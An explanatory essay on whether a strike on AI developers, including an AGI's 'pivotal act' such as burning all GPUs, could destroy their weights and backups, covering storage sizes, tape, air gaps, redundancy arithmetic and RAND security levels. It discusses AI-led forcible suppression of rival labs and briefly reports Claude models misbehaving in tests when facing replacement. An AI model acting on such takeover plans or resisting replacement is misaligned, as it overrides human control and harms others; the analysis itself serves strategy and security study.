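# Could a strike on rival AI developers destroy their backups? Offline and air-gapped copies of model weights and training data

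## What a developer would need to keep, and how copies survive

A large AI model is stored as a set of computer files. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind produce these files on clusters, which are large groups of linked AI chips, usually in one data centre or campus. Several proposals in AI safety and strategy involve a disabling strike on such companies, meaning an attack by software or by force to stop a rival from developing or running advanced AI. The attacker may be a state that fears a competitor's lead, or an advanced AI carrying out a "pivotal act", a deliberate action that permanently and greatly improves humanity's prospects with AI. Copies of the target's files may be kept in a second data centre, on a tape in a vault or, if the developer has published its model, on thousands of other people's computers. If a strike destroys the clusters but misses the copies,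 the rival keeps a good part of what it had.

So suppose that an attacker wiped all of a developer's clusters tonight. What would the developer need in order to resume?

Above all, a developer would need to keep the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the finished model. RAND (2024), a report on protecting weights from theft, treats them as the product of expensive data, improvements to algorithms, and compute (the chips and the operations they perform). It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Whoever holds the weights can skip that investment and needs only the architecture (the model's structure before training) and enough compute to run the model. An engineer can memorize the architecture, and someone who has only the weights may be able to infer it. RAND was concerned with theft, but by the same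 reasoning, one copy of the weights that survived a strike would save most of the investment.

Weights are enough to run a finished model, but a developer in the middle of a training run also wants a checkpoint, a saved state from which training can resume. Most of what a checkpoint adds to the weights is the state of the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts every weight after each batch of data. The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for each weight, which track recent adjustments and set the size of the next one. According to *DataStates-LLM* (2026), a paper on checkpointing, a run cannot restart successfully without this optimizer state. This uses "restart" in a strict sense, since developers routinely take a finished set of weights and train it further with a fresh optimizer. A developer that had lost its checkpoints but kept recent weights would therefore lose some progress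 but still have its model.

To finish the run or train a successor, the developer also needs training data. RAND notes that developers often scrape this data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, so a developer could collect much of it again. Text written by its own staff and contractors is not available elsewhere. The code is so small that storing copies is hardly a problem. Staff knowledge is hard to copy because engineers can write down a procedure but seldom everything they know about why it works. Computing hardware cannot be copied like a file, and a second chip costs as much as the first.

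### How much room the files take

A full checkpoint of a model with one trillion parameters, or individual weights, takes 14 terabytes (TB), seven times as much as the weights alone. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard accounting. Training software commonly stores each working weight as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes, so the weights take 2 TB. The optimizer also keeps a more precise 32-bit version of each weight and two 32-bit running averages, which together add twelve bytes per parameter, or 12 TB.

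MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks for AI hardware, gives nearly the same figure of 15 TB for a trillion parameters, of which 13.2 TB is optimizer state. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* puts the largest checkpoint at 18 TB, probably because the model is slightly bigger. StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0* gives the top category as 1.25 trillion parameters, which at fourteen bytes each makes 17.5 TB.

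Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a public corpus of training text, contains 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and occupies 44 TB. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, produced it from 96 snapshots of the web by the non-profit Common Crawl. The raw snapshot from April 2024 alone was 386 tebibytes, or about 424 TB. The leading developers do not publish their corpora, and pictures and video take more room than text, so a developer's archive could be several times larger than FineWeb.

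Magnetic tape is a common medium for archives of this kind. Tom's Hardware's *LTO roadmap extends to 365 TB per cartridge* reports that a cartridge in the current LTO-10 format holds 40 TB before compression. The cartridge is less than an inch thick.

| What the developer needs | Size in the example | 40 TB cartridges | Can it be copied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 TB | one twentieth of one | Yes |
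| Checkpoint that can resume training | 14–15 TB | under half of one | Yes |
| Text corpus, 15 trillion tokens | 44 TB | just over one | Yes |
| One raw web snapshot | about 424 TB | eleven | Yes |
| Code and architecture | very small | – | Yes |
| Staff knowledge | – | – | In part |
| Compute | – | – | No |

Two cartridges would hold the weights, a full checkpoint and the text corpus, with 20 TB to spare. A rival format from IBM puts 50 TB on one cartridge, enough for the whole corpus. The cost is trivial. A 40 TB cartridge sells for $494 and has an archival life of up to 30 years, according to TechRadar's *40TB LTO-10 tapes quietly go on sale for $494*. The tape drive costs more than $10,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Fujifilm to begin shipping 40TB Ultrium tape cartridges in January 2026*. Developers seldom disclose parameter counts, and a trillion is only a round number, but a larger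 guess changes little. At ten trillion parameters, the weights would take up 20 TB, or half a cartridge, and a checkpoint would take up 140 TB, which would fit on four cartridges.

Tape is slow, however. At 400 megabytes a second, one drive needs about 83 minutes to record the 2 TB of weights and nearly ten hours for the checkpoint. Large training runs save their state far more often than that. Meta reported 419 failures over 54 days when training its Llama 3 models on 16,000 chips. Based on that account, MLCommons estimates that a cluster of that size should save a checkpoint every 9.3 minutes, and a cluster of 100,000 chips every minute and a half. The larger cluster would write almost 400 checkpoints while a single tape drive recorded one. An archive on tape therefore trails the run by hours at best, and by days or weeks if the developer waits that long between copies.

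### Kinds of copy

Engineers make those frequent checkpoints to recover from machine failures, and choose where to store them with that in mind. In the system that Han and colleagues built, each machine keeps recent changes in its own memory and sends a second copy to the memory of a neighbour, while full checkpoints go more slowly to remote storage. The neighbour is in the same rack because copying within a rack is faster and whole racks rarely fail, whereas single machines often do. If a rack loses power, both copies in memory are lost and only the remote storage is left. This design is sensible for accidental failures, but an attacker could choose to disable a whole rack.

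A replica is a live second copy that software updates automatically and that other machines can reach over the network. Replicas protect well against losing a building to a fire, flood or missile, but poorly against an instruction to delete, because the software repeats the deletion on every replica, often before anyone has noticed the first. *Data Integrity*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running reliable services, warns that "replication and redundancy are not recoverability".

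In February 2011, 0.02% of Gmail users found their accounts empty, although Google kept several copies of all mail in several data centres. Treynor (2011), in *Gmail back soon for everyone*, explained that a bug in a storage update had deleted copies across sites. Google recovered the mail from tapes, which the bug could not affect because they were offline. The recovery took days, whereas switching to a replica in another data centre takes milliseconds.

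An immutable backup is a stored copy that the storage system will not let anyone change or delete for a set period. That includes system administrators, according to Pure Storage's *What Is an Immutable Backup?*, a vendor's page. The main purpose is to protect against intruders with stolen administrator accounts, especially ransomware gangs, which encrypt a company's data and demand money for the key. These gangs now target backups before they encrypt anything else, according to SentinelOne's *Air Gapped Backups*. A deep enough flaw in the software that enforces immutability could defeat it, and explosives can still destroy the disks.

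An offline copy is stored on a medium disconnected from every computer and network, such as a tape on a shelf. An attacker cannot reach it over a network, even with stolen passwords, and would have to enter the vault or strike it with a weapon to destroy the copy. However, the copy starts to go out of date as soon as it is made, and it is usable only if the keys and equipment needed to read it also survive. An encrypted tape is useless without its key, and an LTO-10 drive cannot read any earlier generation of tape, so an older archive needs an older drive.

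An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a working computer system and the outside. An official US definition, reprinted in USC's *Glossary Cybersecurity Terms from CISA* (2020), requires that the systems have no physical connection and no automated logical one, so that a person has to carry data across. Like taking a tape off its drive, an air gap is meant to stop an attacker who comes in over the network. But an air-gapped system is still running, so it needs updates and operators, each of which is a possible way in. Storage companies use the term more loosely. IBM's *What is an air gap?* distinguishes physical, logical and cloud air gaps, and ranks the physical kind as the most secure and the most laborious to update and restore. A logical air gap separates the copy from the network with software, so, like an immutable backup, it gives less protection than a tape on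 a shelf against an attacker who can defeat software.

In March 2012, Google had to restore music from offline tapes after a faulty program, designed to erase tracks that users had deleted, also erased about 600,000 that they had not. Google discovered the error more than a month after the program first ran. Engineers had over 5,000 tapes trucked in from off-site storage and loaded them by hand. Although the storage vendor had left 1,862 tapes behind and 17 tapes were bad, they restored 1.5 petabytes in just under seven days, which is 25 times the 60 TB in the worked example. About 161,000 tracks were not on the tapes because the program had erased them before any backup ran. Google attributes the speed partly to luck, because it had held its annual disaster exercise a few weeks earlier. A developer that had never tried to rebuild a model from its tapes could expect more difficulty.

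Google also had working data centres to restore the music to. After a strike on its clusters, an AI developer might have the tapes but no machines to load them into. With a surviving copy and a few borrowed servers, though, it could be running its old model long before it could train a new one. The chips Han and colleagues used in their tests have 80 gigabytes of memory each, so about 25 of them can hold 2 TB of weights, with a few more for working space. By comparison, Meta used 16,000 chips to train Llama 3.

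### The arithmetic of redundancy

Suppose for now that an attack destroys each copy independently with probability d. It then destroys both of two copies with probability d × d, and all n copies with probability d^n.

An attacker with a 90% chance of destroying any single copy (d = 0.9) has only about a 35% chance of destroying all of ten copies. At d = 0.99, that chance rises to about 90%. The attacker must therefore be nearly perfect against each copy to be likely to destroy them all. But to bring the risk of total loss below 1%, a developer needs 44 copies at d = 0.9 and 459 copies at d = 0.99.

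If some copies are more exposed than others, each has its own d, and the probability of losing everything is the product of those values. Adding one copy that is hard to destroy can therefore reduce the risk more than adding many easy ones. With ten replicas at d = 0.99, the risk of total loss is 90%. Replacing one with a tape that the attacker has only an even chance of destroying lowers the risk to about 46%. Matching that reduction with more replicas at d = 0.99 would take 68 of them.

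The assumption of independence is the weak point. The Gmail bug did not toss a coin for each data centre. It was a shared failure, one cause that destroys several copies at once, and a stolen administrator account would be another. Let c be the probability that an attack brings about a shared failure that destroys every copy. With probability 1 − c no such thing happens, and the copies take their separate chances as before. The probability of losing everything is then

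c + (1 − c)d^n

The second term shrinks as the number of copies grows. The first does not, so total loss can never become less likely than c. With d at 0.9:

| Copies (n) | c = 0 | c = 0.05 | c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90.5% | 92% |
| 10 | 35% | 38% | 48% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 20.4% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 5.0% | 20.0% |

With 50 copies and c at 5%, adding another copy lowers the risk by about 0.05 percentage points, while cutting c to 4% lowers it by a whole point. Well before reaching 50 copies, the developer should switch to making copies that differ from the ones it already has.

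Google's engineers also argue that copies should rest on diverse components, because a fault in one layer of a system threatens every copy that relies on that layer. A bug or attack in the software that drives disks, they say, is unlikely to affect tape drives. What counts as diverse depends on the attack, however. Missiles would probably not destroy all of ten replicas at widely separated sites, but if one administrator account controls them, a thief with the password could delete them all. A single strike could destroy ten tapes stored in one vault, though a stolen password would be unlikely to endanger them.

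The formula also assumes that the attacker knows where the copies are. If k is the probability that the attacker has located a given copy, and s is the probability of destroying it once located, then d = k × s. An attacker with perfect weapons (s = 1) who has a 0.9 probability of locating each copy has d = 0.9, which again gives a 35% chance of destroying all ten copies. Locations can also leak together, so a stolen inventory of backups would be a shared failure. But a copy that is in no inventory and unknown to the attacker has a d of zero, which makes the whole product zero. The attacker could then succeed only through a common cause that doesn't require knowing the copy's location, such as malware that spreads by itself to every machine within reach. The probability of such a cause is c, and malware can't reach a tape on a shelf. Even after destroying every copy they have found, attackers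 can't be sure that no others exist.

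## The proposal to "burn all GPUs"

The best-known example of a strike on every rival AI project targets chips, so it involves no search for hidden copies. It comes from *AGI Ruin*, a June 2022 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The essay lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most mental work, will kill everyone. Yudkowsky argued that to prevent this, whoever first builds a controllable AGI would have to use it for something on the scale of "burn all GPUs". GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that most developers use to train and run large models.

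### What makes an act pivotal

Yudkowsky calls an action on that scale a pivotal act. The online reference work Arbital, in its entry *Pivotal act*, defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. By late 2021 researchers were using it for good events that secure a win or drastically raise the chance of one.

The definition is deliberately strict, because people can claim some indirect effect on the distant future for almost any project. Arbital compares AI research to dealing from a deck that contains a few aces, which stand for superintelligences. A red ace is a good outcome, a black ace is a disaster, and either ends the game. A card that changes the aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, but one that slows the dealing by 1% would not, because a black ace may still come up next.

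By that standard, a strike that delayed rivals by only a few weeks would not count. But a strike would not have to stop them permanently. One of Arbital's potential pivotal acts is to prevent hostile superintelligences "only temporarily", and another is to copy human researchers into computers and run them at high speed. At the 10,000 times normal speed in Arbital's example, they would do a century of work in under four days. The length of pause needed therefore depends on what someone can do during it.

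Many people who use the term "pivotal act" have never read its definition. Raemon's *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* links the term's spread to conversations that Yudkowsky's institute released in 2021, where most readers seem to have picked up its meaning from context. They often take it to mean simply shutting down all rival projects.

### Why Yudkowsky thought weaker acts would fail

Yudkowsky expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to do it too, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. If the strongest developers all held back, weaker ones would still get there later. In a written conversation in September 2021 with Richard Ngo, a more optimistic AI researcher, Yudkowsky estimated that in the best case there would be a period of three months to two years when only a few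 developers had AGI. One of them would have to use that time to stop everyone else.

Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that an AI too weak to be dangerous would not help, because building one would not stop Facebook AI Research, Meta's laboratory, from destroying the world six months later. Stopping only that laboratory might leave an open-source group to do it after a year. He concluded that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning uses of AI that are weak enough to be safe but strong enough to stop every other project. His evidence was that people had looked for one without success, and that anything achievable without a powerful AI could be done already. This gives reason to doubt that such an act exists, but does not prove that none does.

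Yudkowsky gave burning all GPUs as an example of an act that would be strong enough. An AGI would design self-replicating nanomachines that would spread through the open air, find the chips and melt them. He wrote that he did not advocate this and that it was "a mild overestimate for the rough power level of what you'd have to do". He thought it needlessly difficult, because the machines would have to work safely among people, animals and everything else on the Earth's surface. He chose it partly because every pivotal act he knew of was politically unacceptable, and he could honestly disown this one. He told Ngo that he had a different act in mind, which he did not name, that would be easier to do safely but just as unacceptable. His disclaimer therefore applies only to burning GPUs, not to pivotal acts in general.

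### Why chips and not files

If a strike erased every set of weights but spared the clusters, the rivals could train new models using largely published algorithms and largely public data. If the strike destroyed the chips instead, the weights would have almost nothing to run on, however many copies survived.

Chips are also a better target than files for an attacker who expects to miss some, because each chip destroyed reduces the rivals' computing power, while deleting copies of a file achieves nothing until the last one is gone. If rivals had a million chips and lost 99% of them, the remaining 10,000 would be fewer than the 16,000 that Meta used to train Llama 3. If a rival had 100 copies of its weights and lost 99, it would still have the whole model. Even so, 10,000 chips could run about 400 instances of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example, at 25 chips each. If an archive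 survived, destroying 99% of the chips would therefore delay the training of a successor but leave the old model in service.

A reader of the essay pointed out that engineers can prune some models to run on CPUs, the general-purpose processors in every computer, with little loss of accuracy. An attacker might then have to destroy all computers. Another reader answered that GPUs are about 20 times better for training. The cost of training a model to a given standard had been halving roughly every 16 months, so developers limited to CPUs would need about six years to make up the difference. They would probably need much longer, because GPUs had made that rate of progress possible.

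Running an archived model takes less computation than training one, however. A model that uses all its weights has to read 2 TB from memory for each token it produces. A good server processor can read about 500 GB a second, so each token would take four seconds and a paragraph would take several minutes. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each token and would be faster. Without GPUs, an archived model could still answer an occasional question, but it would be too slow to do the work of a thousand engineers.

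### One burn or permanent suppression

Readers of the essay also disagreed about whether burning the GPUs would be enough. One objected that the world would treat it as an extreme act of terrorism. The police would arrest those responsible, manufacturers would build new GPUs, and the developers would resume their work, but there would now be a strong taboo against anything associated with AI safety.

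In a comment, Yudkowsky described a more lasting act, which was to burn all GPUs in clusters larger than four and prevent anyone from assembling new ones. He counted the reaction of governments as part of the task, so the act would have failed if a government bombed the AGI's servers or arrested its operators. A defender suggested that the team could first move to a base on the Moon with ten years of supplies, and thought it plausible that the world would give in for a decade or so after such a display of force.

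The objector replied that this made the task far harder than "burn all GPUs" sounded. They argued that a team that could safely hold off every major military power might already be able to build a permanent guard against dangerous AI, and would have solved most of the alignment problem (getting an AI to do what its makers intend). The defender disagreed, because an AI that designs a few machines and thinks about nothing else needs far less understanding of human values than one in charge of the whole future. Yudkowsky accepted that the politics were unsolved. He did not see how any team would get into a position to carry out a pivotal act, since he expected that no owner of a large AI company, and no government where one is based, would knowingly allow it.

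An archive's value depends on whether the attacker destroys GPUs once or keeps suppressing them. After a single burn, manufacturers would start making chips again, and a developer with an archive could be back in service months before one without. Under continuing suppression, both would have to wait for chips. But a tape can last up to 30 years, so the suppression would have to last about that long unless the attacker made the world safe in some other way before it ended.

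### Critch's objections and the replies

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that intending to carry out a pivotal act does harm long before anyone attempts it, though he agreed that unsafe AGI could cause human extinction. He said he had met at least a dozen people who seriously wanted the first company with a safe AGI to shut down all the others by force. The methods he listed included destroying competitors' hardware with tiny robots and hacking into their systems to destroy their data.

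A company with such a plan would frighten its rivals. Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) describes rivals who fear that the company will do something drastic and destroy the world by mistake, so they hurry to carry out their own pivotal act first. They might also fear being hurt if a raid on their hardware went wrong. Other institutions would not want to work with the company.

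Critch also expected trouble inside the company. It would have to hire people willing to break into other people's property, and as it grew they would begin to distrust one another. Its chief executive would have to worry that one of them might sneak out with a thumb drive and use the AGI against the company. If the team obtained a powerful AI, it would feel pressure to use it before competitors could shut it down or defend themselves, and would be more likely to act rashly.

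Rivals who feared a strike could also copy their weights to tape and tell almost nobody where it was, which would be much easier than racing. The longer they had known of the threat, the more such copies an attacker would have to find. An employee could also make an unrecorded copy on a thumb drive. Yudkowsky noted a related difficulty, which is that an attacker does not get a thousand failed tries at burning all GPUs, "because people will notice".

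Critch rejected the inference that the first company with AGI must stop the others itself. He argued that, before it had AGI, the company could demonstrate other alarming capabilities to influential outsiders, who could then help bring in regulation. He thought humanity should have ways to disable AI hardware in an emergency, but that AI companies should not be the ones planning to build them.

Critch's alternative was a "pivotal process", in which many institutions each make part of the change. In his example, the internet becomes much more secure, and a network of devices can use electromagnetic pulses to disable any hardware that appears to be running a rogue AI. Several states and companies would design, build and install different parts of the network. He did not predict that this would succeed, but he thought it would be safer because it could happen piece by piece, and easier because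 no single group would alarm everyone else by trying to change the whole world.

Yudkowsky replied that the process sounded mild only because it was vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. "I said 'burn all GPUs' to be frank about these things being scary," he wrote. Another commenter doubted that the pulse devices could work without explosives. If they needed explosives, the network would be firing something like missiles, sometimes into other countries and sometimes by mistake.

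Others questioned whether governments would act at all. One commenter pointed out that governments had not banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, even though the danger is easier to understand and less money is at stake than with AI. The same commenter thought a single group was orders of magnitude more likely to succeed than a coalition of governments, even allowing for the reactions Critch described. Critch answered that no one can judge the act apart from the intentions that must precede it. About a year later, the commenter partly conceded because governments had moved slightly closer to restricting AI research.

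Some commenters looked for a middle position. One thought that nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but that a well-meaning developer who happened to gain the ability should use it. Another doubted that intending such an act would make the race much worse, since companies already had plenty of reasons to race. Both sides relied on intuition to judge the odds. Critch's objections are strongest against a plan that rivals know about years in advance, which would also give them the most time to hide their archives.

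### Does the act have to hit every rival?

One critic of pivotal acts argued that examples of large companies being hacked prove little, because a pivotal act has to work against 100% of adversaries. The critic added that it would also have to deal with off-site and disconnected backups, which companies already keep as a defence against ransomware.

Whether 100% is necessary depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose five rivals would otherwise build a dangerous AI in 6, 9, 12, 18 and 24 months. Stopping the fastest delays the danger by only three months, because the next one arrives at nine. Stopping the fastest four delays it by 18 months. For a longer delay, the attacker has to stop all five and then watch for a sixth. The critic's standard is right for an attacker who wants to prevent dangerous AI permanently, but too strict for one who needs 18 months and can use them well. A state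 that only wanted to stay ahead could ignore the slowest rivals.

If the attacker does need to destroy every rival's archives, the odds under the redundancy formula are poor. Suppose each of the five rivals keeps ten copies of its weights, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying any one copy. As before, any one rival loses all its copies about 90% of the time, but the attacker destroys all fifty only about 60% of the time (0.99^50). In the other 40% of cases, at least one rival keeps its model. If the chance per copy is 90%, the attacker destroys all fifty about once in 200 attempts. To be 95% sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.9% chance against each copy.

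If each rival replaced one of its ten copies with a tape that the attacker had an even chance of destroying, the attacker's chance of destroying every copy would fall from 60% to 2%. A shared failure, such as a flaw in software that all five rivals used, would improve the attacker's chances against the online copies but not against the tapes.

### A surviving copy without chips

An attacker who had destroyed every GPU and could keep anyone from making more might not care about a surviving backup tape of a model's weights, because the tape's owner would have only CPUs to run the model on. But the tape would stay harmless only if nobody else had GPUs either, since the owner could give or sell a copy to anyone who did.

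Yudkowsky's version would spare clusters of up to four GPUs. Four of the 80-gigabyte chips in the earlier example hold 320 gigabytes, far less than the 2 TB of weights. But engineers can compress each weight from sixteen bits to four, with some loss of quality, which reduces a trillion weights to 500 gigabytes. Two of Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra chips, with 288 gigabytes of memory each, could hold the compressed model. Anyone with an archived copy of the weights could therefore run a large model within the four-chip limit, though training one from scratch would be hopeless.

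How much a surviving archive matters depends on what it contains. If the model is no more dangerous than those already in use, its owner has a useful assistant and a head start for whenever chips become available again. But Yudkowsky also told Ngo that he feared too many people having AGI code that would destroy the world if someone turned up its intelligence. If the archive held code like that, the attacker would have to keep its owner from ever gathering enough chips to turn it up.

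## Weights held by AI companies: preservation against secrecy

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it releases for as long as the company exists. In a 2024 report on theft, RAND advised developers to gather their weights on a few closely guarded systems, which favors keeping fewer copies. Neither was planning for a disabling strike, but both positions affect how many copies a strike would have to reach.

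### Anthropic's promise

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to preserving the weights of all publicly released models, and of all models in significant internal use from then on. The company gave four reasons, none of which concerns an attack. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models had misbehaved when they faced replacement and had no other recourse, and Anthropic hoped that gentler retirement would make this less likely. Some users prefer particular old models. Researchers want to compare old models with new ones. The most speculative reason is that the models might have morally relevant preferences about their own replacement.

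Anthropic called the promise a "small and low-cost first step", which is consistent with the low price of tape storage. It retires models because serving them to users is expensive, and the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models served.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, assumed that the company had been keeping its weights anyway. Mowshowitz worried that the promise covered only Anthropic's lifetime and suggested arranging for someone else to take over the weights if the company failed. In January 2026 Anthropic restated the promise in its constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values it wants its models to have. It added that it would try to find a way to preserve the weights even if it ceased to exist. It made an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete them. An outside custodian would also be useful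 after a strike if it already had a copy.

Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024 and retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users could still talk to it, and programmers could ask for access. Opus 3 therefore stayed on live servers, so outsiders can learn little from its retirement about how the company stores a model that nobody is running. Anthropic has not promised the same access for every model.

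Anthropic does not disclose in any of these documents where it keeps the weights, how many copies it has or whether any copy is offline. It has promised not to delete the weights, which is weaker than promising that they will survive an attack. It could keep its promise for years with only two replicas, both under one administrator account. The promise does not cover training data, optimizer state, unfinished runs or finished models that the company has neither released nor put to significant use.

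In *On model weight preservation*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thought Anthropic had a considerable case for promising to preserve model weights, but argued that it should not have done so. He imagined a model that was found, after some time in use, to be extremely good at designing biological weapons. Anthropic would need to shut it down at once, and keeping the weights might be reckless because an outsider could steal them or an AI could smuggle them out. A reader proposed keeping such a model in an offline, air-gapped facility for researchers to study, with a date for permanent deletion. Anthropic later added an exception for extreme cases that may allow deletion, although its only example is a legal order.

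To delete a dangerous model permanently, a company would have to find every copy of its weights. An attacker would face the same task, but the company should have a list of the copies. That list is complete only if employees have not made their own copies, which is one of the things RAND wanted to prevent.

### RAND's advice on copies

RAND defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the skill, time and money of the attackers that a system could probably withstand. The rules on copies become stricter at each level.

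| Level | Attackers it should stop | Budget per operation | Where the weights may be |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Mostly on a standard cloud provider's servers |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Up to $10,000 | Only on servers, with checks for stray copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million | In a few centrally managed locations |
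| SL4 | Leading state agencies, in routine operations | Up to $10 million | In physically separate setups, each of which may hold a copy |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion | On a completely isolated network or in sealed hardware |

Limiting copies makes theft harder, because a thief needs only one. RAND points out that a company can protect its main systems thoroughly and still lose the weights through a less secure copy elsewhere. At SL3, no more than 20 people may have the ability to copy the weights. Each new full copy, such as one for a new data centre, needs the approval of several people, including a senior executive. A company at this level could still make a backup, but an engineer could not make one without that approval.

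At SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave each protected setup. RAND suggests a limit of 5% of the weights' size per year, so a full copy would take 20 years to transfer out. At SL5, the isolated network may release no more than 50 GB a month in total. At that rate, transferring the 2 TB of weights from the earlier trillion-parameter example would take 40 months, and its 14 TB checkpoint would take more than 23 years. Any portable medium that leaves must hold at most a hundredth of the weights, or 20 GB in this case. A 40 TB tape cartridge, which could hold twenty copies of the weights, would therefore have to stay inside.

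RAND made one exception, for sealed devices modelled on hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant boxes that protect valuable cryptographic keys. Such a device would run the model and allow limited further training but would never output the weights. RAND knew of no existing version. It expected a company to need many of these devices to serve customers, so even a company at the highest security level would have more than one copy of the weights. A device that survived a strike could keep the model in service, but its owner could not use it to load the weights onto new machines unless the designers had provided a way. RAND left open whether they should.

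RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5. In her 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She added that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Such copies are easy to steal, but they would survive a strike on the data centres. As companies improve their defences against theft, they will remove these accidental backups, and their weights will be easier to destroy unless they deliberately create replacements.

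### Loss in the security plans

RAND acknowledged that availability, meaning that the owner can use the system when needed, also matters, but left it for others to address. At SL5 it ranks security well above availability, so staff are not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network even to repair a system that is down. The one measure it labels "backup and recovery" is meant to help staff quickly remove compromised devices and accounts. SL4 covers backups indirectly, by requiring the controls in FedRAMP High, a US government standard for cloud services that includes rules on backing up data.

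RAND noted that soldiers broke into data centres across Myanmar during the 2021 coup, and that foreign forces might attack sites holding important models. It treated such attacks as a way to steal weights, but an army able to seize a data centre would usually find it easier to destroy it.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the task force's draft rules, takes a broader view of the threat. It lists availability among its aims and notes that states have reasons to stop rivals from acquiring advanced AI as well as to steal it. But the draft has no section on backups. It adapts ten families of controls from a catalogue by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and these do not include contingency planning, the family that covers backups. Backups may be added later, since the draft covers only measures that take years to prepare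 and the full version will build on existing government standards. But a secure vault at a second site would also take a long time to build, which is a reason to include it now.

The draft does at least allow companies to move a backup. It places the weights in air-gapped "Weight Enclaves", each inside a single facility, and a company may have several. Anything too large for an enclave's narrow outgoing link must travel on encrypted physical media, which a courier could also use to carry a spare copy. This is more permissive than RAND's limit on portable media. But the vault that receives the copy would presumably have to meet the same standards as the enclave, including shielded walls and guarded double doors, which would make it far more expensive than keeping the copy on a shelf.

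For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society what mattered most. Their first priority was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets, and their eighth was a tamper-proof module for weights. Backups are not among the ten priorities they ranked highest.

In the 2025 talk, Thiergart could say only that a sabotaged developer might take days, weeks or months to catch up. Thiergart thought that if AI were by then doing much of AI research, the developer could permanently lose its place in the race because of the delay. In that case, a backup that takes weeks to restore would be much less useful than one that takes a day.

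### One more survivor, one more thing to steal

The risk of loss depends mostly on the best-protected copy, while the risk of theft depends mostly on the worst-protected one. Suppose a thief has a 2% chance of stealing each copy, a strike has a 50% chance of destroying it, and these chances are independent. With n copies, the chance that at least one is stolen is 1 − 0.98^n, and the chance that a strike destroys them all is 0.5^n.

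| Copies (n) | Chance of theft | Chance of total loss in a strike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50% |
| 2 | 4% | 25% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 0.1% |

A second copy cuts the risk of loss by 25 percentage points and raises the risk of theft by only two. Going from five copies to ten cuts the risk of loss by three points but raises the risk of theft by almost nine. If a strike is certain, a developer that considers theft and loss equally bad should keep five copies, one that considers theft ten times as bad should keep two, and one that considers it a hundred times as bad should keep only one. A developer that considers them equally bad but puts the chance of a strike at one in ten should also keep two, because the lower chance reduces the benefit of extra copies tenfold.

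There are good reasons to consider theft worse than loss. Nobody can recall stolen weights, and thieves can remove the safety training, whereas a developer with money and chips can retrain a lost model. After a disabling strike, though, the developer would have few chips left, and replacing the model could take as long as rebuilding the clusters.

Some precautions, such as isolating the network, reduce both risks, because attackers who cannot get in can neither copy the weights nor erase them. If a cyberattack has a 30% chance of success against each of two enclaves, it destroys both copies 9% of the time, compared with 90% for the ten replicas in the earlier example. But a developer that moved its weights from ten ordinary data centres into two enclaves would be more exposed to bombing. If missiles have a 90% chance of destroying any one building, they destroy both enclaves 81% of the time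 but all ten replica sites only 35% of the time.

### Encrypted archives and their keys

Encryption lets a developer make more copies of its weights without adding as much to the risk of theft. From SL2 upwards, RAND asks companies to encrypt stored weights with at least 256-bit strength. The encrypted file is useless without the key, so a developer could put tapes in a dozen vaults and worry much less about the loss of one. It would still have to guard the key very carefully, but a 256-bit key takes up only 32 bytes, compared with 2 TB for the weights.

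But all twelve tapes now depend on the key. If the developer kept it only in the clusters and a strike destroyed them, the tapes would be unreadable, and extra tapes would not help. Giving each tape its own key helps only if the developer also stores the keys in separate places. RAND accepts this risk at SL5, where it recommends an "irrecoverable key policy", under which a lost key cannot be retrieved any other way and the data is permanently lost.

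A company that had to delete a dangerous model, as in Häggström's example, could use this weakness by destroying the key and leaving the tapes where they were. An attacker who reached the key could also destroy it.

Spare copies of the key would make loss less likely, but each would be another thing to steal. The developer can instead split the key, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. In the simplest version, the key is the height where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder receives one other point on the line. Any two holders can draw the line and read off the key, but a single holder learns nothing about it, because lines through one point can cross the axis at any height. The developer can require three holders out of five, or any other combination, by using a curve in place of the line.

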